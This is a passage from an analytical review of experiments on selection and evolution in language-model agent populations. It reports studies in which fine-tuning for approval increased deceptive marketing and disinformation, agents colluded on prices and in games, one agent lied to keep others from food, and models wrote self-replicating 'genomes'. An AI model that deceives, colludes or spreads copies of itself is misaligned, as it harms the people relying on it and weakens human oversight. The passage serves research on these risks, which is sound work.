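| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
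| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also used populist rhetoric and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often. The largest increase was in Qwen's disinformation, which rose 188.6 per cent, from about 17 to 49 posts in a test set of 1,024. This is well beyond sampling noise. Llama's misrepresentation increased by about three pitches, which could easily be chance. El and Zou averaged three runs of the automatic check, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

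The abstract makes gains in performance and increases in harmful behaviour look more closely linked than they were. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales, from Llama with ordinary fine-tuning, with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama with text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. Only the social media figures come from the same model and method. Llama went against the trend on this task, with posts that became more popular and contained less disinformation after both kinds of training.

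El and Zou did not include a neutral control, in which a model trains on a randomly chosen message from each pair. This control might matter because a model that trains on its own output can change even when nobody judges the output. With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent, while its win rate hardly changed. Either the rise was noise, or something other than the audience's preference produced it. A direct check would be to count false claims in the winning and losing messages of each training pair.

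The researchers also asked people to choose between pitches from the trained and the untrained Llama. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent), so some of the gain in persuasiveness carried over from simulated customers to people. The test did not measure whether false claims were the reason.

This procedure involves a kind of selection, since it keeps one message and discards the other. But it selects among the outputs of one model, within a training process that El and Zou control. Their result is good evidence that a company that optimises for approval can get more disinformation without asking for it, but not that dishonest models displace honest ones.

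### Learning from rewards and from peers

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) kept the agents' weights and instructions fixed during the test. The agents only read a growing record of past choices and rewards. In one experiment, an agent could solve mathematics problems directly, which reduced its reward by 0.2 units, or with a coding tool, which reduced it by 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. An agent that could solve easy problems unaided earned more on them without the tool. On a hard problem, using the tool increased the expected reward if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

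Han and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to use the tool, either by reinforcement learning or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then gave the agents easy problems and tested them on hard ones. After five rounds, the reinforcement-learning version's tool use on hard problems had fallen from 57 to 17 per cent and its accuracy from 59 to 45 per cent. The untrained model's tool use fell from 45 to 25 per cent, but its accuracy fell only from 55 to 50 per cent. The agents had learned to use the tool less, which was correct for easy problems but made them less accurate on hard ones.

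This is more like thawed bacteria acclimating than like evolution. An agent restarted without the record should return to its original behaviour, because nothing else about it has changed.

In a second experiment, eight agents decided at the same time in each of three rounds whether to collude, then saw what everyone had done. If enough agents colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent. If too few did, it shrank by 20 per cent. Abstainers kept what they had, so colluding was profitable on average only when success was more likely than not. With a threshold of four colluders, training against collusion lowered the initial rate from 76.8 per cent to 57.1 with DPO and 35.7 with reinforcement learning, but the rates then rose again. In one run of the reinforcement-learning version, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. With thresholds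 of six or eight, early failures discouraged collusion, which often fell to nearly zero.

Imitation is closer to selection than private learning is, because agents can copy each other's behaviour. But all eight agents ran on the same model and read the same record, so each may have worked out that enough others would join in, rather than copying them. The printed reasoning suggests this, since agents count the earlier colluders and guess how many will follow. Collusion is also harmful here mainly in name, because nobody in the game loses anything when it succeeds.

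Alignment held up better in a bargaining experiment, where two groups with opposite aims negotiated a value over six rounds. Han and colleagues counted the agents that failed to push in the direction their role required. These failures became more common over time with the untrained Qwen model and GPT-4.1 mini, but stayed consistently low after DPO. The DPO result doesn't fit the paper's general conclusion that alignment erodes quickly under feedback.

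### One adviser for two sellers

Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices high without an agreement, for example because each fears a price war. Economists compare prices with the competitive equilibrium, where no seller can earn more by changing its own price alone, and with the monopoly price, which a single owner of all the products would choose. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) showed that small changes in the wording of instructions strongly affect how far prices rise above the competitive level. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the agents in the 2024 study reached prices above that level without any instruction to collude.

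Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, asked whether automatically improving the agents' instructions makes collusion worse. Two GPT-5.2 agents each sold one product for 30 periods in each of four simulated markets. Both read the same page of strategic guidance, which started out empty. After each of three rounds of markets, another model read the full records and rewrote the guidance. The guidance could not include specific prices or be used to share secrets.

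Total profit did not change significantly, but the distance between each seller's profit and its monopoly profit shrank, with a p-value of 0.03 for the third revision against the start. If Tian compared all three later rounds with the start on both measures, at least one result this strong would appear by chance about 17 per cent of the time. A shorter distance also needn't mean that customers pay more. Suppose a monopoly would earn 10 from each product. Two sellers that earn 13 and 5 are on average 4 away from their monopoly profits, and two that earn 9 each are only 1 away, but both pairs earn 18 in total. Tian does report a more even division of profit, steadier prices and similar behaviour in new markets.

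The baseline agents already charged more than the competitive price, so optimisation did not create the collusion. Competition between the sellers did not shape the guidance either. Tian states that the rewriting model's objective was to maximise the sellers' combined profit, which is highest at the monopoly price. Each new text also replaced the old one whether or not it had earned more. The experiment thus resembles two firms sharing one adviser, who makes a series of informed revisions to the guidance. In a test of competition, each firm would have its own adviser, and firms would copy whichever guidance earned the most.

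*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that collusion usually weakens when the agents differ, although a difference in model size can strengthen it because the larger model sets a high price and the smaller one follows. A plain instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices below the competitive equilibrium, almost to cost. Selection could indirectly make collusion easier by making a population uniform, as happened in most token-market runs when one founder's descendants took over, because similar agents usually collude more easily.

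### What copying would add

Defenders of the evolutionary reading can reasonably reply that companies already copy agents that perform well, and that such copying would spread whatever those agents had learned. How easily the learned behaviour spreads depends on where it is stored.

| Experiment | What a copy must include to inherit the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | The rewritten instructions |
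| El and Zou | The fine-tuned weights |
| Han and colleagues | The record of earlier rounds |
| Tian | The shared guidance |

All of these are easy to copy. Suppose that one bidder in twenty uses revised instructions and the others use the original ones. If bidders leave copies in proportion to the average win rates in the experiment, 37 and 6 per cent, the revised instructions reach about 25 per cent of the population after one generation, 69 per cent after two and 93 per cent after three. Selection would cause most of the spread of the deceptive instructions in this population, even though it had no part in producing them.

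However, if all agents learn the same lesson for themselves, selection has no differences to act on, and copying does little more than give new agents a head start. Copying matters most when only a few agents learn the lesson. The calculation also assumes that win rates stay constant as deceptive bidders become common, but clients might stop believing bidders or start checking their claims.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three kinds of evolution mathematically. In its model, individuals inherit a tendency to choose one of two actions, and a change in the environment makes the old tendency a poor one. Under Darwinian evolution, the tendency is fixed for life, and adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best type starts out rare. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they learned. Under agent-directed evolution, they also generate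 several variants of themselves and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian evolution the slowest. On this account, the outer process doesn't depend on a deceptive variant arising by luck.

But the model also supports the opposite worry about learning, that when an agent judges its variants against the wrong target, more search takes it to the wrong behaviour faster, even as its measured performance improves. Natural selection acts on real outcomes instead of the agent's own evaluation, so it can correct the error, though perhaps slowly. Among the bidding agents, selection would therefore work against lying if deceived clients took their business elsewhere, and would favour it if they never found out.

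### Traits the reward never named

This leaves open how training can increase a harmful trait that nobody rewards. Soubki and colleagues call such a trait a hitchhiker. Before turning to language models, they tested the idea on a toy system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of the answers. Traits more common among good answers spread, traits more common among bad answers declined, and traits that no answer had could not appear.

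The experiment that paired arithmetic questions with another person's suggestions shows why deference spread in only some conditions. If a model guesses at random among four options and the suggestion is right with probability p, an answer that agrees with the suggestion earns a reward with probability p, and any other answer earns one with probability (1 − p)/3.

| Suggestion is right | Reward rate, agreeing answers | Reward rate, other answers | Deference to wrong suggestions after training |
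|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | Near zero |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | Near zero |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | Almost complete |
| 75% | 75% | 8% | Almost complete |
| 90% | 90% | 3% | Almost complete |

Soubki and colleagues measured deference by giving the model 512 fixed questions, each with two different wrong suggestions. They compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when someone suggested it and when someone suggested the other one. A model that ignores suggestions scores zero, and one that always copies them scores one, so mistakes alone don't count as deference. The result held across three training runs per condition.

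Including a correct suggestion in half of the training questions was enough to make the model almost completely deferential, even though every condition rewarded only correct answers. This is more worrying than if the reward had been badly chosen. The conditions in which suggestions were no better than a guess gave clear null results.

Hitchhiking can also improve behaviour. The market that fined wrong answers made agents more accurate, and their prompts came to ask for careful working, although the market did not reward it and rewriting alone may explain part of the change. Competition could likewise favour good or bad traits in the experiments on deception. If clients checked claims before signing, agents who made false claims would lose bids, and agents' other habits would then spread according to how well they fit with honesty.

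Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of a model while it trained on word problems. At the start, five correlated positively with correct answers, five negatively and five not at all. The positively correlated features generally became stronger, the negatively correlated ones became weaker, and the uncorrelated ones changed little. The initial correlation predicted the direction of change but not its size. Most of the change happened within the first three to five of the 20 training steps, though accuracy kept improving after that.

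The method has limited use as a warning system because it can attribute a change to selection only after the change has happened. The calculation needs the model's probabilities from both before and after each step. A forecast would need assumptions about how the correlations develop. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows the unwanted trait, but this works only for traits that someone has thought to measure.

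## Populations that survive or die without an assigned score

In most experiments so far, researchers decided what counted as success, such as a benchmark score, an audience's approval or a signed contract. Other researchers write only the rules of a small world, with food that runs out or a fixed amount of computing, and then let agents live, reproduce or die. Such a world could bring out traits that nobody thought to reward or measure, but it also makes the cause of a change harder to find.

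### TerraLingua: agents that die and notes that remain

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, places 20 agents, all running on the same open 32-billion-parameter model, on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent starts with 50 units of energy, loses one per step and gains energy by stepping on food. It dies when its energy runs out or when it has lived 100 steps. It sees only nearby cells, where it can talk to other agents, give them energy or steal theirs. It can also spend energy to produce offspring, and it can write artifacts, short texts that remain after their author dies. Other agents can read, edit, move or destroy these artifacts.

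Offspring inherit a list of numbers for traits such as honesty, agreeableness and dominance, and each agent reads its own numbers at every step. Most of the numbers range from −1 to 1. When an agent reproduces, each number has a 50 per cent chance of changing by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. A simple program generates these mutations with no preferred direction, whereas in the donor game a language model rewrote the strategies.

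The researchers ran each of eight conditions five times, for up to 3,000 steps per run. The table leaves out two conditions, one without personality traits and one with a charge for writing artifacts, because the paper plots their average durations but doesn't give the exact values.

| Condition | Average duration (steps) | Artifacts per agent | Longest chain of artifacts, average |
|---|---|---|---|
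| Core: scarce food, memory of one step | 1,671 | 5.31 | 175 |
| Agents can't see artifacts after writing them | 2,251 | 3.29 | 51 |
| No encouragement to explore or set goals | 1,590 | 2.33 | 152 |
| Memory of 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 | 200 |
| Memory of 20 steps and plentiful food | 419 | 3.70 | 102 |
| Encouragement to be creative | 108 | 9.62 | not stated |

The agents posted food locations, survival guides, a wiki and proposals for sharing energy. Late in one run, some agents ordered others to report to a central point, and others replied with manifestos for independence. Hostile acts were rare, which the paper attributes to the cooperative habits that models acquire in training. In one case of deception, an agent warned that food was sparse in the south, and its recorded reasoning shows that it wanted to keep the others away.

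The text artifacts don't seem to have helped the populations survive. Populations lasted longest when agents couldn't see any artifacts, and they might have lasted even longer if runs hadn't stopped at 3,000 steps. The paper suggests that agents make better decisions when they have less to read, which fits the short survival of agents with longer memories. More food didn't help either. The two long-memory conditions differ only in food supply, and the populations with more food died out sooner, though with five runs each this may be chance. Agents told to be creative neglected food and reproduction, and their populations lasted barely longer than one lifetime. Changing a few sentences in the prompt had a larger effect than anything the paper reports about inherited traits.

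### Accumulation without evidence of selection

*TerraLingua* provides good evidence that texts build on earlier ones. A Claude model judged which artifacts each new one had drawn on, and the longest chain of descent averaged 175 steps in the core condition. It averaged 51 when artifacts were invisible, which is a useful baseline because those agents could pass on ideas only through messages or their own memory. The longest chains occurred with long memory, even though those populations lasted less than half as long as the core ones, so chain length depends on more than whether agents can read artifacts.

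Some agents certainly left more offspring than others, but the paper's main results cover artifacts, behaviour and social groups, not changes in inherited traits. Artifacts were on average as complex in the condition without traits as in the core condition, scoring 0.68 in both. Agents without traits had no heritable personality on which selection could act, so texts can become complex without selection on personality.

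Artifacts are also unlikely to give their authors' families an advantage, because any passing agent can read them. But on average, 41 per cent of the agents in an artifact's own community read it, compared with 6 per cent of outsiders, and the method for finding communities gives heavy weight to ties between parents and offspring. Useful texts might therefore favour some families over others. Testing this would require counting each community's descendants.

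Selection could act among the texts themselves if some had more descendants because of their content. A few texts in *TerraLingua* became hubs with over 30 links. But a text that appears early or lies next to food will also have more readers, whatever its content. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* used neutral runs to show how unequal lines of descent become by chance, and *TerraLingua* has no such runs.

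The inherited traits would be easier to test. All except the drive to reproduce, which has a different range, start at random values between −1 and 1 and mutate equally in both directions, so without selection their averages over many runs should stay near zero. If dominance rose in nearly all of the longer runs, that would be evidence of selection for it. The researchers have published their data, so this test may not need a new experiment.

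### Words that replace one another

*Evolutionary Ecology of Words* (Suzuki and Arita, 2025) uses a simpler world in which the heritable unit is the name of an animal. Eighty individuals, each carrying one name, move at random on a 16-by-16 grid. When two meet, Google's Gemma 2 model judges which animal is stronger, and the winner's name replaces the loser's. Each name also has a 5 per cent chance of mutating at each step, in which case the model lists ten similar species and the program picks one at random.

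In ten trials of 300 steps, the populations began with much the same well-known animals but ended with different ones. Tigers or a falcon dominated some, while others ended with whales, sharks or dinosaurs. Suzuki and Arita also ran one long trial with 200 individuals and 2,000 steps, which produced 3,704 names. Blue whales were most common at first, followed by venomous and poisonous animals such as the golden poison frog. At the end, the parasite that causes the deadliest form of malaria made up as much as 60 per cent of the population.

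In the word model, a name spreads only if Gemma 2 judges the animal to be stronger than its opponent, and no real fight can correct a wrong judgment. The names therefore adapt entirely to the model's judgments about animals, whereas bacteria in Lenski's flasks multiply if they grow faster on glucose, whether or not anyone understands why. One trial ended with both "orca" and "killer whale" among its ten most common names. These are the same animal, but the model could give them different results against the same opponent.

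The program also stores the first answer for every pair of names and reuses it, so one odd judgement holds for the rest of the run. Suzuki and Arita think these fixed outcomes may have made identical words spread too quickly, and they suggest allowing draws and random winners in future versions. The same concern applies to any population judged by a language model, as in El and Zou's experiment, where simulated customers chose between sales pitches, because selection will favour whatever the judge rates highly, even when that rating is mistaken.

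Some names leave more copies because of the judge's answers, so this world has selection in a way that *TerraLingua* may not. A rough calculation supports this for the long trial. If a coin decided each contest and every mutation produced a new name, two randomly chosen individuals would share a name at most about 9 per cent of the time. When one species holds 60 per cent of the population, they share a name at least 36 per cent of the time. But mutations often produce names that have appeared before, and a model that keeps suggesting famous killers would also make those names common. Runs that kept the usual mutations but replaced the judge with coin tosses would measure that bias.

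### Language models as organisms

In both of these worlds, the language model itself never reproduces. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) made the model the organism, a very small network with a text as its genome. A computer runs the text as a program that builds an offspring network and trains it to recite the same text. This recitation becomes the genome of the next generation. The mathematician John von Neumann had proposed using a description in this way, both as instructions and as something to copy, for self-reproducing machines.

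Mutations are errors in the recitation. They are blind, unlike those in GEPA, because nobody asks the network to improve anything. Hintze ran the organisms in a sealed environment without network access, where an offspring couldn't copy its parent's files.

Hintze first followed one lineage for three generations and took 20 recitations from each network. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 were exact copies. If errors are independent, that is about one wrong character in 5,400. None of the 17 inexact copies could reproduce, because the text is almost entirely program code and nearly any change breaks the program. To find out whether harmless mutations are inherited, Hintze added a passage that the computer ignores. A small spelling error arose in that passage. All 20 offspring of the mutant carried it, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them.

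Writing a working genome required a capable model. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the originals while working as Hintze's coding assistant. He then sent one request for a genome to nine flagship models, and five succeeded. Opus 5.5 was among the four that failed, because its provider's content filter blocked the direct request. Two of seven open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters also succeeded, but none of the 18 smaller or compressed models that Hintze ran on his own machines did.

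### How selection improved a poor copier

The first organism copied itself too well to improve much, so Hintze designed a worse one. Only about 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies, and its genome included 48 adjustable entries that a mutation could alter without killing the organism. A hundred organisms competed for 16 generations, each with the same computing budget B. An organism that spends C on its own training and R on each copy leaves

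k = ⌊(B − C)/R⌋

offspring, where the brackets mean rounding down. With B = 40, C = 15.6 and R = 1, in units of a trillion arithmetic operations, the ancestor left 24. The next generation consisted of 100 organisms drawn at random from all the offspring, and those with broken genomes simply failed to develop. An organism could therefore succeed by training cheaply or by copying accurately, and Hintze assigned no other score.

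By the end, 92 per cent of a typical working organism's offspring were exact copies. Two mutations caused this, and all 88 working organisms in the last generation had inherited both. Each had disabled two of the adjustable entries.

| Organism | Exact copies among its offspring |
|---|---|
| Ancestor | 2 of 24 |
| With the first mutation | 12 of 21 |
| With both mutations | 21 of 25 |

Hintze ran this experiment with only one population. Still, drift is unlikely to explain why the mutations spread, because the difference in copying is so large. If one of ten working organisms leaves 12 exact copies and the others leave 2 each, the first one's descendants make up 40 per cent of the exact copies in the next generation and 80 per cent in the one after. But luck may have determined which mutations arose in time to spread. Only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms worked in generations 1 to 3, and another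 run might have found a different route or died out.

### What decays when nothing selects it

Hintze then gave organisms extra content and followed three individual lineages, this time choosing the survivors by a score. In each, the parts that did not count toward the score deteriorated.

One genome contained a short story by Ambrose Bierce that the program never used. Its score rewarded accurate and cheap copying, and the cost of a copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The story lost its title and many words and shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 characters. Shorter genomes are cheaper to copy, so selection probably favoured some of these losses even though it did not depend on the story's content. Another genome contained 100 facts, each a question with its answer. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had changed, and the organism answered 84 of the questions correctly.

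The remaining lineage's task was to steer a simple agent to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Its score rose from about 48 per cent, roughly that of a random controller, to 100 per cent in 107 steps. It learned this quickly because its genome included a procedure that introduced errors almost only into the part that controls the task. The same search without a language model took about as long. Only the task counted towards the score, and the copying machinery got worse. One early mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and a later one damaged the procedure that generated the useful errors.

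This resembles a mutation accumulation line, except that selection maintains one trait while the others decay. Agents selected on one benchmark could similarly lose abilities that the benchmark doesn't test, although Hintze's organisms are far simpler than any deployed agent.

### Selection against mutation itself

When most mutations are harmful, parents that make fewer copying errors leave more working offspring, so selection lowers the mutation rate. The rate can't fall to zero in living organisms, because perfect copying takes too much time and energy and drift overwhelms very small advantages. Software can copy a file exactly with very little of either. A language model that reproduces by copying its own weights can therefore multiply without its weights evolving.

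Hintze tested whether evolution could lead to this state by using each network's weights as its genome. Each network produced a program that copied its weights with a few random changes. Hintze rewarded performance on the block-catching task, and each additional correct trial out of 80 raised fitness by 20 per cent. He ran 100 populations of 100 organisms at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

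Average accuracy among the working organisms rose from 50 to between 57 and 60 per cent and then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, which changed about one of a network's 10,761 weights per copy, most populations died out as harmful mutations accumulated. Twelve survived because nearly all their organisms had acquired the same small error in their programs, which switched off mutation. An organism that copies itself perfectly has a 50 per cent advantage over one whose mutated copies fail a third of the time, which is more than it would gain from another correct trial. However, it can't improve any further without mutation.

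Hintze tried to prevent this by giving a fitness of zero to every offspring identical to its parent. All 80 additional populations died out, either because damage accumulated or because too few offspring differed from their parents. He tested only a few mutation rates and network designs, and left open whether a better design could avoid the problem.

The result limits one version of Hendrycks's argument. An AI system that spread by copying its weight file would have no variation in its weights for natural selection to act on. But the instructions, notes and memory that accompany the weights could still vary from copy to copy, and most of the experiments described so far evolve these.

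### Why teaching doesn't yet work for larger models

A large model can't recite everything it learned from trillions of words, so its genome can't contain its knowledge. Its offspring would have to learn from text the parent writes. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest language models in general use. The model was too weak to write a genome, so he first trained it to recite one.

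The offspring learned the genome long before they learned much else. After about a billion tokens of the parent's text, most of the genomes they recited worked. After two billion, the offspring's advantage over guessing on a set of benchmarks was still only about a third of the parent's. The offspring did best on text like the parent's own and on facts the parent was most confident about. Hintze expects more losses in each further generation because of model collapse, though he measured only one generation.

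Hintze judges the method infeasible for now because of the cost of training and the loss of knowledge. Training the two-billion-token offspring took about three days on a powerful consumer graphics card. He estimates that training a hundred offspring on ten billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one such card. That is too long for an amateur, but a company with a thousand cards could do it in under two days. For large developers, the bigger obstacles are the loss of knowledge and the much higher cost of teaching a larger model.

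His projections of the loss are uncertain. One fit suggests that offspring would level off at 41 per cent of the parent's advantage however long they trained, but a straight line fits equally well. He also estimates that ten billion tokens would pass on about two thirds of what the parent knows, which conflicts with the 41 per cent unless the two figures measure different things. He did not test having a model copy its weights exactly and then train the copy on an inherited and changing collection of text.

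### Survival in place of a score

A score can reward something that merely accompanies reproduction. When Hintze first ran the poor copier, an organism was more likely to be drawn as a parent the less training it used. A mutant that had lost its settings barely trained and took 99 of the 100 parent draws in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. When he instead let organisms spend a fixed budget on offspring that had to work, the same ancestor became a good copier.

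Without a score, selection can act on any trait that affects survival. The designers still have a lot of influence because they set the food supply and the resources needed to reproduce, much as the payment rule influenced the simulated market. They have less control over how long a population lasts. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) notes that survival pressure removes the agents the researchers want to observe, and it tested an alternative in which all agents survive but only some reproduce. Attacks, which had made up 9 to 14 per cent of actions at moderate survival pressure, disappeared. The paper attributes the agents' behaviour to what the model learned in training. If so, much of the difference between the two setups reflects how the model responds to new rules, and selection may have played no part.

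An experiment without language models avoids that difficulty. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, studied populations that reached over 60,000 agents in a grid world with food and water. Each agent had a small neural network whose weights started random and changed only through random mutation between generations. Since the networks had no prior knowledge and the mutations were blind, the appearance of a useful skill is good evidence of selection, as it is in bacteria. In worlds of at least 256 by 256 cells, agents with a compass evolved to collect food inland and return to water in all four runs at each size. Populations in smaller worlds died out more often. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, says a larger population has more time to recover from early accidents (John, 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn’t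 Trained, But Evolves?*).

These runs took from under an hour to about ten hours on one graphics processor, so Bejjani and colleagues could add 32 runs at one world size and 64 at another. Populations of language model agents need much more computation, which probably explains why *TerraLingua* starts with 20 agents and has five runs per condition.

Populations also change the environment they live in. In one of Bejjani and colleagues' runs without a compass, agents wandered ashore and died there, which moved most of the food material out of the water until the population starved. In *TerraLingua*, later generations live among thousands of texts that their ancestors never saw. A researcher running a competition assay between an ancestor and its descendant would therefore have to choose whose environment to use, and the choice might affect which one wins.

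Cognizant AI Lab gave up more control in July 2026, when it opened the world to the public (*TerraLingua Is Now Open*, 2026). Users of its *TerraLingua* website can choose the model, traits and motivating instructions of the agents they add. The lab also planted a satirical scripture about search rankings to see how the population would react, and the scripture became an ethical framework (Cognizant AI Lab, 2026). In that world, a trait can become common because its carriers reproduce, because users keep adding agents that have it, or because the researchers wrote something that encouraged it.

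## How the designs compare with a microbial evolution experiment

Controlled experiments can separate causes that act together in the public *TerraLingua* world, but most experiments on language model agents use only a few of the controls that microbiologists rely on. The table compares the main agent experiments with Lenski's microbial evolution experiment.

| Experiment | What offspring inherit | Source of variation | What selects | Population | Generations or turnover | Runs | Neutral control | Do agents know of the selection? |
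|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenski's *E. coli* | Genome | Random mutation | Growth on scarce glucose | Millions of cells | 82,000 generations | 12 | No | No |
| Vallinder and Hughes | One-sentence strategy | Model writes a strategy after reading the survivors' | Richer half survives | 12 | 10 generations | 5 per model | No | Yes |
| Willis and colleagues | Choice of model and attitude | Random switch | Users imitate higher payoffs | 512 | 2,000 generations | 100 per game and group size | Calculated | No |
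| *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* | System prompt | Model rewrites the prompt | Bankruptcy, then copying of the most profitable | 20 | 25 rounds, about 18 or 50 replacements | 10 per condition | Yes | No |
| Gurkan and colleagues | Program | Model rewrites the program | Nothing | 1 | 300 steps | 30 for each of four instructions | The experiment is one | No selection |
| Agrawal and colleagues (GEPA) | Prompts | Model rewrites after reading errors | Benchmark score | Growing pool | Up to 7,051 attempts at tasks | 1 per benchmark | No | Rewriting model gets the scores |
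| Zhang and colleagues (Darwin Gödel Machine) | Agent's code | Agent edits the code after reading its errors | Benchmark score | Growing archive | 80 steps | 1 or 3 per benchmark | No | Agent reads its own results |
| Pelleriti and colleagues | Program | Model edits the program | Evaluator's score | Growing archive | 100 steps | 121 over 16 tasks | No | Editing model gets feedback |
| Ying and colleagues | Nothing is copied | Agent rewrites its own instructions | Nothing | 2 | 1 revision | 3 per model | No | No selection, but agents learn who won |
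| *TerraLingua* | Personality numbers | Random changes | Energy, lifespan and reproduction | 20 at the start | Up to 3,000 steps | 5 per condition | No | They see their remaining energy and lifetime |
| Suzuki and Arita | Name of an animal | Model lists similar animals | Model judges contests | 80 | 300 steps | 10 | No | No |
| Hintze (poor copier) | Text that builds the organism | Copying errors | Fixed computing budget | 100 | 16 generations | 1 | No | No |

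The populations are tiny by microbial standards, and most runs last only a few generations. The biggest difference is the source of variation. Variation is random in *TerraLingua*, in Hintze's organisms and in the experiment by Willis and colleagues, so adaptation there is evidence of selection, much as it is in bacteria. In the other designs a language model proposes the variants, so adaptation could also come from the model's rewriting. Only the simulated market controls for this, by running an unselected population with the same rewriting beside the selected one. Willis and colleagues did not need this control because their mutations are symmetric. The "Neutral" condition of Ying and colleagues is a revision without guidance towards honesty or deception, not an unselected control.

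### Ancestors that depend on a company's model

Researchers can store a prompt without error, but its effect depends on the model, which usually belongs to a company. Pilgrim and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that the model behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 will stay the same for its lifetime, so researchers can make reliable comparisons until the company stops offering it. To test a tenth-generation donor game strategy against its first-generation ancestor, an experimenter would need access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because running both strategies on a newer model would be a different experiment. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem.

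The environment needs preserving as well. Pelleriti and colleagues excluded from their collection any search they couldn't rerun against its original evaluator. A language model that plays the customer or the judge is part of the environment, and a company can withdraw it just as easily.

A revived agent should also start with only what it inherited. In *TerraLingua*, this means emptying the short memory that each agent rewrites at every step.

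### Competing against the ancestor

Among these experiments, the nearest thing to a competition assay comes from El and Zou, whose trained models competed with their untrained versions for an audience. They measured wins, however, not copies. A full assay for agents would put evolved and ancestral prompts in one population and let the usual rule decide who gets copied, with rewriting switched off so that every copy is exact. If E is the number of evolved agents and A the number of ancestral ones, the relative fitness per generation over t generations is

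w = [(E_t/A_t) / (E_0/A_0)]^(1/t)

A population that goes from ten evolved and ten ancestral agents to fifteen and five in two generations gives w = √3, or about 1.7. With twenty agents, chance alone often produces such a shift, so the assay needs many repetitions. It also needs different starting mixtures, such as two evolved agents among eighteen ancestral ones and the reverse, in case fitness depends on how common a variant is. The experimenter's records can replace Lenski's neutral marker by tracking which agent is which, so the label never has to appear in anything the agents read.

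Prompts also make it easy to test which part of an evolved variant matters. Biologists can insert a single evolved mutation into another strain and measure its effect, a technique that Kawecki and colleagues recommend for checking causal links between genes and fitness. The same test on a prompt only requires editing text. One could add "Silence is mandatory" to the market's ancestral prompt, compete the edited prompt against the unaltered ancestor, and repeat this for every other sentence that became common. Sentences that spread but give no advantage on their own probably spread alongside useful ones, unless they work only in combination.

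### What counts as a replicate

Pseudoreplication is the error of treating measurements that share a cause as independent. In the market's neutral condition, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, but the rise wasn't significant over ten runs after correction for multiple tests. If someone treated the 200 agents in the first round and the 200 in the last as independent, a standard test comparing 76 correct answers with 134 would give a p-value below one in a hundred million.

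The agents in a run share ancestors and also get the same question each round, so each run's final accuracy is measured on a single calculation, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Pilgrim and colleagues rightly treated the run as the unit of analysis. They also used the same ten sets of questions in all three conditions, so an easy final question would raise accuracy in every condition, though it could still distort a comparison between the first and last rounds. Testing the final prompts on a few hundred new questions would remove this noise.

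The number of runs limits what an experiment can establish. If a trait is equally likely to rise or fall by chance, five runs will all move in the same direction one time in sixteen. The five donor game runs per model therefore can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 on a test of whether the trait rose or fell between the start and end of each run, even if all five agree. Six runs that agree can reach it, and ten give a p-value of 0.002. Large totals can also hide a lack of replication. The 121 searches that Pelleriti and colleagues collected are spread over four frameworks, 16 tasks and five models, so most of the 320 possible combinations have no run.

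Replicate runs on one base model resemble flasks that all started from one clone, so they support claims only about that model in that environment. Kawecki and colleagues note that using several ancestors can reduce statistical power, because each may respond differently, but makes the conclusion more general. For agents, the loss of power seems well worth accepting, given how much the models differed in the donor game and as mutation operators. For a claim about language models in general, each model counts as one observation, no matter how many runs it gets. Two models from the same developer may behave too similarly to count as independent observations.

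### Matching the neutral runs

A neutral control should rewrite prompts as often as the selected runs do. Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random in each neutral round, which nearly matches the average of 1.99 bankruptcies per round in the token condition. The accuracy condition averaged only 0.74, so its prompts were rewritten little more than a third as often as the neutral ones. If each rewrite has the same effect, the neutral rise of 29 points over 50 replacements corresponds to about 11 points over the accuracy condition's 18.5 replacements. Selection would then account for about 46 of the 57 points gained in the accuracy condition, rather than the 28 left after subtracting the full neutral rise. Fixing the number of replacements per round in every condition would make this adjustment unnecessary.

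The mutation operator must also stay the same. In their program chains, Gurkan and colleagues switched to a fallback model whenever the first one repeatedly failed to write a valid program. This is sensible engineering, but in a selection experiment it could change the operator partway through a lineage, and more often in some conditions than in others. Gurkan and colleagues recommend first running a chain without selection to see whether an instruction keeps producing new variants. An experimenter could do this for each base model before choosing the instruction for the main study.

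### Moving evolved prompts elsewhere

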